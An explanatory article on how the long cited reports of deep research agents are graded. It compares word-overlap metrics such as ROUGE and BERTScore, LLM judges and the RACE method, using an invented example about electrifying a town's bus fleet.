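# Grading the reports of deep research agents: the limits of text matching and AI judges

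## What does a deep research agent write, and what would grading it involve?

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes an open-ended question, plans how to investigate it, searches the web and reads what it finds over many steps, and then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI launched one in ChatGPT in February 2025. Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and several Chinese companies offer others, and people use them for market analysis, literature reviews and due diligence (an investor's checks before a deal). These reports have no answer key, so graders usually either compare them with an existing text on the same question or ask a language model for a score. Both methods miss serious failures.

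### From question to report

An ordinary language model goes straight from a prompt to its output. Google's deep research agent plans, searches, reads and iterates before producing its output, according to its developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*. *Deep Research*, a survey of such systems by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides the work into four parts. In query planning, the agent splits the question into smaller ones. It can do this all at once, one after another so that later questions build on earlier answers, or as a tree whose branches it can abandon. In information acquisition, it searches and filters the results. In memory management, it keeps, updates and drops findings as they accumulate. In answer generation, it turns the remaining findings into a text with sources.

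*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes the loop in mathematical notation. Before step $t$ the agent has a research state $s_{t-1}$, which holds its plan, its evidence so far and its notes. It picks an action $a_t$ (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), gets an output $o_t$, and updates its state to $s_t$. After the last step $T$ the agent writes the report from $s_T$. A page the agent never opened, or opened and then dropped, therefore cannot inform the report, and an early misreading can affect every later search.

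Agents also make mistakes when writing the report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists three typical failures: the agent overlooks a conflict between its sources, fills a gap with material that none of them supports, or drifts away from the original request during a long run.

Google estimates that its agent uses about 80 search queries, 250,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 60,000 tokens of output for a typical task, costing $1 to $3. A larger version may use up to 160 queries and 900,000 tokens of input, for $3 to $7. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is 60. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gave a range of 5 to 30 minutes for its own agent. Users of Google's agent can also ask to see the research plan and change it before the search begins, which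 settles part of what the report should cover.

### Why a report is unlike a short answer

A grader can check an answer to "What year did the bus depot open?" by comparing it with the correct year. Some well-known tests of web-searching agents, including BrowseComp, work this way. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that this method does not carry over to long reports with many claims.

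The reports differ most obviously in length. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 16 systems the same 144 research questions, and the systems' average report lengths ranged from about 630 words to almost 9,000.

A research task can also have more than one good answer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, describe two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050. One estimates total spending and tests how far the estimate depends on its assumptions. The other divides older people into groups and looks for business opportunities in each. Both do what the task asked, and a reader might reasonably want either.

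A deep research agent can write very different reports from the same prompt. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent Google's agent an identical cybersecurity prompt ten times. The median report had 5,292 words and cited 79 distinct web addresses. For each pair of reports, they computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items found in both divided by the number found in either. The median was 0.12 for named entities (companies, products, hacker groups and so on) and just over 0.01 for cited addresses. The second figure probably overstates the disagreement, because two different addresses can carry the same information. The study also covered only one system and one prompt, and it did not check whether any of the reports was correct. Still, the low overlap makes it hard to justify using any one report as the reference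 text for grading the other nine.

Facts also go out of date, so a report has to be graded as of a particular date. A price that was right in March may be wrong by October, and a grader who looks it up in October will mark down a report that was correct when the agent wrote it. Some grading methods allow for this. *DREAM* (2026) gives the current date to the model that extracts claims for checking, so that a phrase like "current status" has a definite meaning, and *RubricAtlas* (2026) has a rule on whether information was valid at the research cutoff.

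Finally, the claims in a report rest on sources that the reader has mostly not seen. Few people will open 79 links. Most readers will see a citation after a sentence and assume that the source supports it.

### The Arden report

An invented example makes the failures easier to follow. The town of Arden runs 24 diesel buses from a single depot. Its council asks a deep research agent whether the town should replace them with electric ones, and how fast. Twenty minutes later, the agent returns a clearly written 5,000-word report with 60 citations, which recommends replacing the whole fleet within two years. Most of the report is accurate. Five of its features matter here.

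| Feature | In the sources | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | "Electric buses cost less to run per kilometre than diesel buses." | "Each kilometre is cheaper on battery power than on diesel." |
| Reversed comparison | "Electric buses lost more range on the hill routes than on the valley routes." | "Electric buses lost more range on the valley routes than on the hill routes." |
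| Citation that does not support its claim | A battery maker's page with an eight-year warranty and no figure for service life | "The batteries will last twelve years", with a link to that page |
| Omitted essential fact | A public letter from the grid company: the depot's connection can charge six buses a night, and a larger one will take three years | Nothing |
| Conclusion that does not follow | Lower running costs, but a much higher purchase price | "Because each kilometre is cheaper, replacing the whole fleet will save the town money." |

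The paraphrase is a control, which a sound grading method should not mark as an error. The reversed comparison uses exactly the words of its source in a different order, and a council that believed it would send its first electric buses up the hill. The battery claim may well be true, since batteries often outlive their warranties, but the link is wrong. The grid company's letter shows that the timetable would fail, because 18 of the 24 buses would have no charge in the morning. Even a careful reader of the report could not discover this, because the report never mentions the letter. The false conclusion starts from a true premise, but the report never compares the saving with the purchase price, which it gives two pages earlier.

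### The qualities a grader may care about

These faults are of different kinds, so it helps to distinguish six qualities. Truth is whether the claims are correct. Citation support is whether the cited page backs the claim the agent attached it to. Coverage is how much of what a good answer should contain is in the report. Reasoning is whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. Fit to the request is whether the report answers the user's question within any limits the user set. Readability is how easily a reader can find and understand what is in the report.

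Published schemes divide the grading in other ways. Wu and colleagues grade responsiveness, evidence, reasoning, synthesis (how well the findings combine into something useful for the task) and readability. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) grades comprehensiveness, factuality and presentation. Under factuality, it measures support first among the claims that carry a citation and then among all claims. A report with one well-sourced claim and a hundred uncited ones would score very high on the first measure and very low on the second.

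A check on one quality usually misses problems with the others. Factuality checks can catch unsupported statements, as Huang and colleagues note, but they cannot penalise an agent for leaving out knowledge. *Nomad* (2026) similarly notes that every number in a report may have a proper source while the claims around the numbers have no support in the cited text.

Real systems show the same unevenness. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, tested agents on 100 tasks, each with a short checklist drafted by experts. The English version of MiroFlow, an open framework, met 72% of the checklist items, more than any other system, but its citation accuracy was only 23%. That figure may rest on few links, since its reports averaged only two citations that held up. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the best citation accuracy, 66%, and met 58% of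 the items. Coverage itself can also be uneven. Huang and colleagues score breadth, across the main directions of a topic, separately from depth, along chains of related facts. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research came third of 16 in depth and eleventh in breadth.

Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much weight to give each of these qualities. Wu and colleagues give responsiveness and evidence 30% each, reasoning and synthesis 20% between them, and readability 20%. Readability therefore counts as much as reasoning and synthesis combined, which may suit some readers but would serve Arden's council badly. Yu and colleagues are stricter and require a good report to be grounded in its evidence, consistent across sources and complete, all at the same time. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) adds that the relevant qualities vary with the question,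 so there is rarely a single reliable verifier for long reports.

### Some terms of measurement

Pointwise judging scores one report alone, and pairwise judging picks the better of two. Wu and colleagues use both because a pointwise score does not identify which contributions make one report more useful than another, and pairwise judging picks a winner even when both reports are bad.

Precision is the share of what a report contains that is correct. Recall is the share of what it should contain that it does contain, so coverage is a kind of recall. Suppose the Arden report makes 200 claims, of which 190 are correct, and suppose a good answer needs 20 facts, of which it has 19. Precision and recall are both 95%, and the plan still fails, because the missing fact is the grid connection. One remedy is to weight the facts. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* computes coverage as

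$$Cov(r) = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of report $r$ on item $i$ and $w_i$ is that item's weight. If the grid connection has weight 10 and the other 19 facts have weight 1, Arden's coverage drops from 95% to 19/29, about 66%. The arithmetic is easy. Somebody must first know that the grid connection belongs on the list, and that it deserves a 10.

A scoring method's agreement with people is how often it reaches the same verdict as human graders. Wu and colleagues built an evaluator that matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, or 86.25%. Some matches would occur by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Their kappa was 0.746, which is a good result, though the sample was small.

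A grading method is stable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes it in a way that should not matter, such as swapping the order in which a judge sees two reports. It is valid if its score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A method can be stable without being valid. For example, counting a report's words gives the same total every time, but the total does not measure quality.

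Differences in length make coverage scores harder to interpret. Seven of the models that Huang and colleagues tested used the same frozen copy of Wikipedia, the same tools and the same budget. Apart from one tie, ranking them by coverage gave the same order as ranking them by length. To check whether length explained the scores, Huang and colleagues reran the seven on 24 of the questions with a target of 1,200 words. The gap in coverage between the best and the worst shrank from 17 percentage points to 11, though the same three models stayed on top. Some of the original gap therefore probably came from length. It is hard to tell how much, because the models did not keep to the target (one of the top three averaged nearly 1,500 words) and because a longer report can legitimately contain more facts.

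### What the scores are for

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Companies use scores to compare products. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026), Google's announcement of its current agents, reports how often the April 2026 version beat the December 2025 version in an internal evaluation by experts. A comparison like this only needs to put the versions in the right order, so a method can overrate both by the same amount without affecting the result.

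Flaws in grading matter more when the scores are used for training. OpenAI trained its agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. To train on whole reports, developers need tasks with reliable grading criteria, as *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) observes. If the score doesn't account for missing facts, training doesn't reward the agent for finding them.

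The remaining use of grading is to decide whether to trust a report. Haas and Tadepalli suggest a nightly job that has exhaustive due diligence reports ready for a team of analysts by morning. At launch, OpenAI warned that its agent could invent facts, draw wrong inferences, treat rumours as authoritative and fail to convey uncertainty. Google still recommends that users review the citations to verify the sources. A user who followed that advice would catch Arden's battery claim and perhaps the reversed comparison, but would not find the grid company's letter, which the report does not cite. A high average score for the product on other people's questions would not help the council find the letter either.

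## Why does comparing a report with a reference text fail?

Comparing an answer with a known correct one works well when the question has a single short answer. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 such questions for AI assistants. One asks how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, and the answer is 90. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on history, science, politics and other topics. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), they are hard to solve, but their short answers make them easy to check.

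### Matching short answers

The basic method is exact match. A program first normalises both answers, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, punctuation, articles and extra spaces. Then it checks whether the two are identical. If $\hat{a}$ is the agent's answer and $A$ is the set of accepted answers,

$$EM(\hat{a}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } norm(\hat{a}) = norm(a) \text{ for some } a \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

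*Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) uses rules like these. It treats 18.0 and 18 as the same number, and for two of its question sets it accepts any alias on a list, so "NYC" could count as "New York City". Mialon and colleagues also reduce the variation beforehand by prompting the assistant to write numbers without commas or units and to leave out articles and abbreviations.

*BrowserAgent* (2025) notes that exact match still rejects some correct answers because nobody anticipated their wording. BrowseComp therefore uses a language model to compare answers. Its grading prompt, which *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) reuses, tells the model to extract the final answer and judge only whether it matches the correct one, allowing a small margin of error for numbers. The prompt also tells the model not to try to solve the question.

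For answers this short, the choice of grading model hardly matters. In *HyperBrowseComp*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) had three other models regrade 3,384 answers to 423 difficult questions. Each model agreed with the original grade on more than 98.7% of the answers, and overall accuracy changed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

To achieve that reliability, a second person checked that each question had only one correct answer. If other answers also fit, the checker could ask for an extra detail to rule them out, such as that a book contains exactly 13 illustrations of cats. Adding such details to the request from Arden's council would still allow more than one good report on electric buses.

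### Counting shared words

The usual way to compare longer texts is to count the words they share. The best-known overlap metric is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for grading summaries. *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of the summarisation papers it surveyed.

ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Let $c_x(g)$ be the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the reference text $x$, and $c_y(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the new text $y$. Then the number of matches is

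$$M_n = \sum_g \min(c_x(g), c_y(g))$$

Recall $R$ is $M_n$ divided by the number of n-grams in the reference, and precision $P$ is $M_n$ divided by the number in the new text. The usual score combines them as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L replaces $M_n$ with the length of the longest common subsequence and divides by the number of words instead of n-grams. This subsequence is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed.

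Suppose the reference text for Arden contains the sentence "Electric buses cost more to buy but less to run than diesel buses", and we compare two other sentences with it.

| Sentence | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric buses cost less to buy but more to run than diesel buses | No | 1.0 | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 | 11/13 ≈ 0.85 |
| Battery vehicles have a higher purchase price and lower operating costs | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

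The false sentence has the same 13 words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. Swapping "more" and "less" breaks only two of the 12 word pairs, "cost more" and "but less". The pairs "more to" and "less to" remain because "to" follows both words in both sentences. The longest common subsequence contains every word except the two that were swapped. Since the sentences are equally long, precision, recall and $F_1$ are equal for each measure.

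The true sentence shares no words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0. Some versions of ROUGE reduce words to their stems first, which turns "costs" into "cost" and produces one match. The score then rises to 0.08.

ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L do penalise the reversal, but the penalty shrinks as the text grows. In a 5,000-word report that otherwise matched its reference exactly, the same reversal would lower ROUGE-2 by about 0.0004.

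### Comparing meanings

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed an embedding similarity that can recognise paraphrases. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects both the word and its context. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. BERTScore pairs every token $x_i$ of the reference with the most similar token in the new text and averages the similarities. It then does the same in the other direction:

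$$R = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{x_i \in x} \max_{y_j \in y} \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{y_j \in y} \max_{x_i \in x} \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

The final score is again $F_1$. In the bus example, "buses" can now match "vehicles", "buy" can match "purchase" and "run" can match "operating", so the paraphrase gets credit.

The reversal is harder to catch. Each token can match the most similar token anywhere in the other sentence, so "more" can still match "more", although it now describes the running costs. The new context changes the word's vector, but probably not by much, and averaging over all the tokens reduces the effect further. If the two swapped words match at 0.80 and the other eleven at 0.98, the average is still 0.95.

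Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness with pairs of sentences that differ by a word swap, like "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. ROUGE-L scored 0.74 on ordinary pairs of questions but only 0.54 on the word swaps. BERTScore dropped from 0.76 to 0.69, which still means it got nearly a third of the comparisons wrong. A classifier trained on such swaps reached 0.83, which suggests that better similarity measures could fix much of the problem.

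BERTScore values are also easy to misread. *RECOM* (2026) compared AI answers to Reddit questions with the replies people had written, and the scores were between 85.3% and 86.6%. Answers paired with replies to a different question scored 84.2%. Zhang and colleagues recommend rescaling each score $R$ with a baseline $b$ from random pairs, as $(R-b)/(1-b)$. With 84.2% as the baseline, the seemingly high scores become 7% to 15%.

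### How the metrics did on long answers

The clearest evidence against ROUGE comes from paragraph-length answers to questions on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that topped the public leaderboard for this task. They then compared its score with the scores of answers that should have done very badly and answers that should have done very well. The scores below are ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100.

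| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| RAG, an earlier system that searches for sources | 16.1 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest answer by a person | 21.2 |
| The leaderboard-topping system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question got a higher ROUGE-L score than a real system and came close to the human answer's score. The highest-scoring system outscored the human answer, but people preferred the human answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%, and the rest were ties. Longer outputs tend to get higher ROUGE-L scores on this task, which partly explains the mismatch. The human answers may also have been unusually different from one another, because Reddit users can read earlier replies and avoid repeating them.

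In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) asked whether other metrics did better. They hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and economics, to choose the better of two answers and explain why. The experts made 260 judgements on 140 pairs, some with two human answers and some with one from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers then compared the experts' choices with those of 12 automatic metrics. ROUGE matched the experts' choice 58% of the time and BERTScore 57%. Always choosing the longer answer matched it 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 80% of the time.

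The ROUGE and BERTScore figures cover only 109 pairs, few enough that flipping a coin could plausibly produce 58%. But Xu and colleagues also used larger sets of judgements from earlier work. On 1,923 pairs of model answers, ROUGE agreed with people 53% of the time and BERTScore 51%. On pairs from the 2021 study's data with one human answer and one model answer, both metrics did worse than chance.

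*LFQA-E* (2024) argues that this comparison may have been unfair because the experts had no checked reference answers to judge against. It tested 17 metrics using references that experts had checked, and still found that automatic metrics failed. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) used human ratings of 2,079 answers and found that answer style, answer length and question type can all bias automatic metrics, but that grading in finer detail reduces the bias for some of them.

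All of these answers were much shorter than a deep research report. Direct tests on full reports are rare, partly because researchers have moved on to other methods. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) identifies 17 benchmarks for systems that write scientific or research reports, and the 12 it summarises all use LLM judges.

The closest recent test is *EuroExec* (2026), which gave six models the kind of decision tasks executives face and had experts score the answers. Experts also wrote reference answers for 32 tasks. Across individual answers, the expert scores correlated at 0.37 with ROUGE-Lsum, a version of ROUGE-L for longer texts, and at 0.27 with BLEU, an overlap metric for translation. ROUGE-Lsum therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in the expert scores.

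The two word-overlap metrics tracked expert scores too weakly to rank the models. Experts gave Fable 5 an average of 4.15 and Opus 4.8 an average of 3.68, but both scored 0.43 on ROUGE. Three other models tied at 0.41, although their expert scores ranged from 3.30 to 3.78. Both metrics did put Mistral Large last, as the experts did, so word overlap may identify a clearly weaker model even if it can't separate the good ones.

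### What a perfect similarity measure would still miss

A perfect similarity measure would always detect when two passages mean the same thing. It would accept the paraphrase about battery vehicles and reject the reversed costs, but it would still compare a report with one particular text.

Two good reports can differ, as the two on Japan's elderly consumers do. Similarly, one report for Arden might advise buying six electric buses now and the rest once the grid connection is ready, while another might advise waiting three years and then replacing the whole fleet at once, because prices may fall. If one were the reference, even a perfect measure of similarity would give the other a low score, because the two do differ.

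Adding more references helps somewhat. ROUGE can use the highest or average score over several references. *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020) warns that ROUGE's designers intended it to be used with several, while common datasets supply only one. But the questions in the Reddit experiment had about 12 human answers each, and copying the question still scored well. Twelve expert reports on Arden's buses would also cost far more than twelve Reddit replies and might still not cover every sensible plan.

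The reference can also leave out something true and important. If a report repeats the reference sentence on bus costs and adds "and the depot can charge only six buses a night", the ten extra words have no match, so precision falls to 13/23 and ROUGE-1 to 0.72. The sentence that got the costs backwards scored 1.0. A perfect similarity measure would catch the reversal but still treat the charging limit as unmatched. Using recall alone would remove the penalty, but the report would get no credit for its most useful fact, and an agent could pad its reports without lowering its score. A list of criteria can include the charging limit even when no existing report mentions it.

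Some references go out of date. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 research tasks for *LiveResearchBench*, many of which require current information. One asks for a history of artistic styles up to the day of the test. They rejected string matching because reports vary too much and because questions like these have no fixed correct answer. Keeping a reference current would mean redoing the research before every test.

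Finally, comparing a report with a reference text doesn't check the report's sources. If Arden's reference also says that the batteries will last twelve years, the claim matches, even though the link leads to a page about an eight-year warranty. Krishna and colleagues built a system that was supposed to base its answers on Wikipedia paragraphs it had retrieved. When they replaced those paragraphs with random ones, its ROUGE-L score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. Its top place on the leaderboard didn't reveal that it was hardly using its sources.

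Giving an LLM judge the reference makes the comparison more flexible. However, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that references help such judges but are not always sufficient.

### Where matching is still useful

One advantage of matching is speed. Zhang and colleagues needed 15.6 seconds to compute BERTScore for 2,998 translated sentences on a single graphics card, and 5.4 seconds to compute BLEU. Another advantage is that the same texts, metric and settings always give the same score, so other laboratories can reproduce the result. The scores can also agree closely with how people rate the outputs when good outputs resemble one another. For 16 systems that translated German into English, the correlation with human judgements was 0.97 for BLEU and 0.999 for BERTScore. Good translations can vary much less than good reports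 because they have to convey what the original text says.

Researchers disagree about how far these advantages carry over to longer scientific texts. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a scientific question-answering competition whose headline metrics are ROUGE and BERTScore. *SurGE* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written surveys of scientific literature, reports ROUGE and BLEU scores but leaves them out of its official metrics because they miss errors of meaning and logic.

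*STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) defends ROUGE as a stable and reproducible metric for the same kind of text. It argues that recall reflects how well a survey covers its topic and that precision is sensitive to invented content. The point about recall is plausible, since a survey that skips a subject will usually lack its vocabulary. The point about precision is weaker, because an agent can invent a claim using only words from the reference, as the reversed bus sentence does.

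Matching suits the structured parts of a report better than its prose. A program could check whether the Arden report gives the right number of buses, charging limit and date for the new connection, just as it would check short answers. Lists of sources are also structured, and one benchmark for deep research agents is based on them.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ReportBench*, started from 678 peer-reviewed surveys of scientific literature. For each survey, a language model wrote a research request to which that survey would be the ideal answer, with a cutoff date to keep agents from using later work. Li and colleagues chose a balanced set of 100 requests and compared the works each agent cited with those the survey cited. Precision is the share of the agent's cited works that the survey also cites, and recall is the share of the survey's cited works that the agent also cites.

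*Needle in the Web* (2025) points out that the same article can appear at several web addresses, so comparing addresses would not work well. Instead, a language model opens each cited page, decides whether it is a scholarly article, and extracts the title for comparison. In a separate check, another model compares each cited statement with its source. The table shows the results for two deep research agents and for o3, the model behind OpenAI's agent, when it is given ordinary search tools.

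| System | Works cited per report | Precision | Recall | Cited statements that match their source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 0.385 | 0.033 | 78.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 0.145 | 0.036 | 72.9% |
| o3 with search tools | 12.3 | 0.299 | 0.031 | 31.4% |

The recall figures are very low partly because the surveys cite about 153 works each. A report with ten citations could not exceed a recall of about 0.065, even if all ten matched. Li and colleagues advise treating recall as secondary, because many of a survey's citations support the same or overlapping statements.

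Precision has a more serious weakness because it counts every cited work that is not in the survey as an error. More than 60% of the works that OpenAI's agent cited, and more than 85% of those that Google's agent cited, were not in the survey. Some may have been irrelevant, but others may have been good papers that the experts who wrote the survey overlooked or had no room for. Experts could rate a sample of the unlisted works to estimate how many are good, but that would give up some of the speed and low cost that make matching attractive.

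A report can also cite the right works but use them incorrectly. o3's recall was almost as high as that of OpenAI's agent, and its precision was not much lower. But fewer than a third of o3's cited statements matched their sources, compared with nearly four fifths of the agent's.

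## How does a language model grade a report?

ROUGE gave a higher score to a sentence that reversed Arden's bus costs than to a correct paraphrase. A language model can usually distinguish such sentences, because its output depends on how the words fit together as well as which words occur. This is the main reason researchers started using LLM judges. The judge's prompt contains the user's request, the report and grading instructions. The judge outputs a score or a choice between reports, usually with a short justification.

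### The case for LLM judges

A developer can adapt an LLM judge to a new task just by changing the prompt. The same model can grade a literature review for its coverage of the field and Arden's report for whether its timetable is practical. The judge doesn't need a reference text, although it can use one.

LLM judges are also cheap. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the most widely used methods for grading deep research reports. It cost an average of $0.13 per query with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and $0.04 with the smaller o4-mini. To check the method, experts spent 225 hours grading 200 reports.

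The best evidence for LLM judges is that they can agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), compared pairs of chatbot answers. In comparisons without ties, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human grader 85% of the time, and two human graders picked the same winner 81% of the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) counted agreement differently on the same benchmark and got 67% for GPT-4 and 83% for people. When it corrected for chance with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, the figures were 0.40 and 0.48.

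AI judges have also done well on harder material. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several models checked answers to professional questions against lists of criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts slightly more (kappa 0.605) than the experts agreed with each other (0.589). *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each pair. The model matched 68% of the individual expert judgements, though with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Two experts matched each other less often than the model matched them. The model also agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

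*BenGER* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to grade solutions to problems in German law. The judge passed a statistical test for replacing an expert grader on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by language models. Deep research reports are also written by language models, so this result suggests caution in using AI judges to grade them.

### A prompt that asks for a score

The simplest judge is a single prompt. Du and colleagues wrote one as a baseline for their method. They told the model to act as a strict, meticulous and objective evaluator, gave it the request and the report, and asked for an overall score between 0 and 10 with a brief justification. The prompt contains no criteria, so the model has to apply its own standard.

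In preliminary experiments, Du and colleagues found that models scoring reports one at a time tended to give all of them high marks, which hid differences in quality. Girrbach, Su and colleagues measured the same tendency on shorter texts in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025). They gave 12 judges 5,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. On a scale of 1 to 10, the better responses often scored above 8, but two judges gave even the worse ones an average between 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that most responses look good in isolation.

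When a judge gives mostly high marks, it often gives two responses the same score. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave a higher score to the response GPT-4 preferred in 50% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised the figure to 93%, so about 43% of pairs were tied. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27%.

One way to break ties is to look at the model's probabilities. Before a model outputs a score, it assigns a probability $p(i)$ to each possible score $i$. Girrbach and colleagues used these probabilities to compute an average:

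$$S = \sum_i i \, p(i)$$

Suppose 8 is the most likely score for each of two reports. For the first, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 8 and 0.4 to 9, so $S$ is 8.4. For the second, it assigns 0.7 to 8 and 0.3 to 7, so $S$ is 7.7. This method improved average accuracy by up to five percentage points, but it requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers.

Some judges give lower scores than human graders do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared several judges with human graders on 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. One judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and another 189 below. On average, the judges gave the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points too many and the strongest fifth 216 too few. The more general problem may therefore be that judges use too little of the scale, although the pattern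 was reversed on a set of long narrative essays.

A language model can score a poor report far too highly. Chen and colleagues describe a user who wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecules might point in any direction. The report was about 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on how the molecules were oriented. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

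### How RACE works

Du and colleagues designed RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation) to distinguish more clearly between reports. They use it to grade reports on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench, half in Chinese and half in English. Experts wrote the tasks in 22 fields, and the number of tasks in each field reflects its share of 44,019 research requests that people had sent to a chatbot with web search.

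RACE grades four dimensions: comprehensiveness (coverage), insight (the depth and value of the analysis), instruction following (fit to the request) and readability.

The judge begins with the request alone and proposes a weight for each dimension, with the four weights adding up to 1. It does this $T$ times, and RACE averages the results to smooth out chance variation. If $w_d^{(j)}$ is the weight of dimension $d$ in trial $j$, the final weight is

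$$W_d = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_d^{(j)}$$

The prompt includes an example about investing in electric vehicle charging stations in the suburbs. The example gives insight the largest weight, 0.35, because an investor needs a sound judgement on whether the plan is feasible.

Next, the judge writes criteria for each dimension and gives them weights $w_{d,k}$, which again add up to 1. The prompt's example is a request about the effect of remote work on commercial property, and one criterion is whether the report covers offices, shops and industrial space, with figures such as vacancy rates. The judge still hasn't seen a report or done any research of its own. For Arden, it would probably write a criterion about charging infrastructure, but it couldn't know that the depot can charge only six buses a night.

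Before grading, a model removes all citations and reference lists from the report, because long or complicated citations can distort the scores. The judge then receives the cleaned report and a reference report on the same task. For each criterion, it compares the two and gives each a score from 0 to 10. Unlike text matching, this comparison can reward a report for containing something the reference lacks.

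Finally, RACE combines the scores. If $s_{d,k}(R)$ is the score of report $R$ on criterion $k$ of dimension $d$, then

$$S(R) = \sum_d W_d \sum_k w_{d,k} \, s_{d,k}(R), \qquad \text{RACE} = 100 \times \frac{S_{target}}{S_{target} + S_{reference}}$$

Here is how the calculation might look for Arden, using the weights from the charging-station example and invented scores.

| Dimension | Weight | Arden report | Reference report |
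|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Weighted total | | 8.0 | 8.5 |

The Arden report's RACE score is 100 × 8.0/(8.0 + 8.5), or 48.5. A report with a total of 9.0 against the same 8.5 would get 51.4.

None of the four dimensions measures truth or citation support. The judge may lower a score when it notices a false claim, but the method doesn't require it to check. It also can't detect that Arden's battery claim links to the wrong page, because the link is removed before grading. DeepResearch Bench checks citations with a separate method called FACT.

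### What a score of 50 means

A score of 50 means that the judge rated the report and the reference equally. The ratio keeps most scores fairly close to 50. If the reference earned 8.5, even a perfect 10 gives the report a score of only 54.1. Du and colleagues suggest reading RACE scores of 45 and 50 like human scores of 90 and 100, but this understates the difference in the judge's own marks, because a report with a score of 45 earned about 82% of the reference's total.

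The reference's score can also change with the report it's compared to, because the judge scores the two together. For example, the same reference might get 8.5 beside a weak report and 7.8 beside a strong one.

Du and colleagues chose the references from reports that Google's Gemini agent wrote in about April 2025, not from reports by experts. As one would expect, that agent's other reports score close to 50. They scored 48.88 in the original study and 49.71 in a later one, *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The system introduced in *FS-Researcher* scored 53.94.

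*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reproduces the official leaderboard of September 14, 2026. Ten of its 14 systems scored above 50, and the best scored 55.99. The Gemini agent from 2025 scored 49.98. The benchmark had switched to GPT-5.5 as its judge but kept the old references. A score of 55.99 therefore means that GPT-5.5 rated the system's reports well above those of an early deep research agent, but it doesn't show how they compare with an expert's report.

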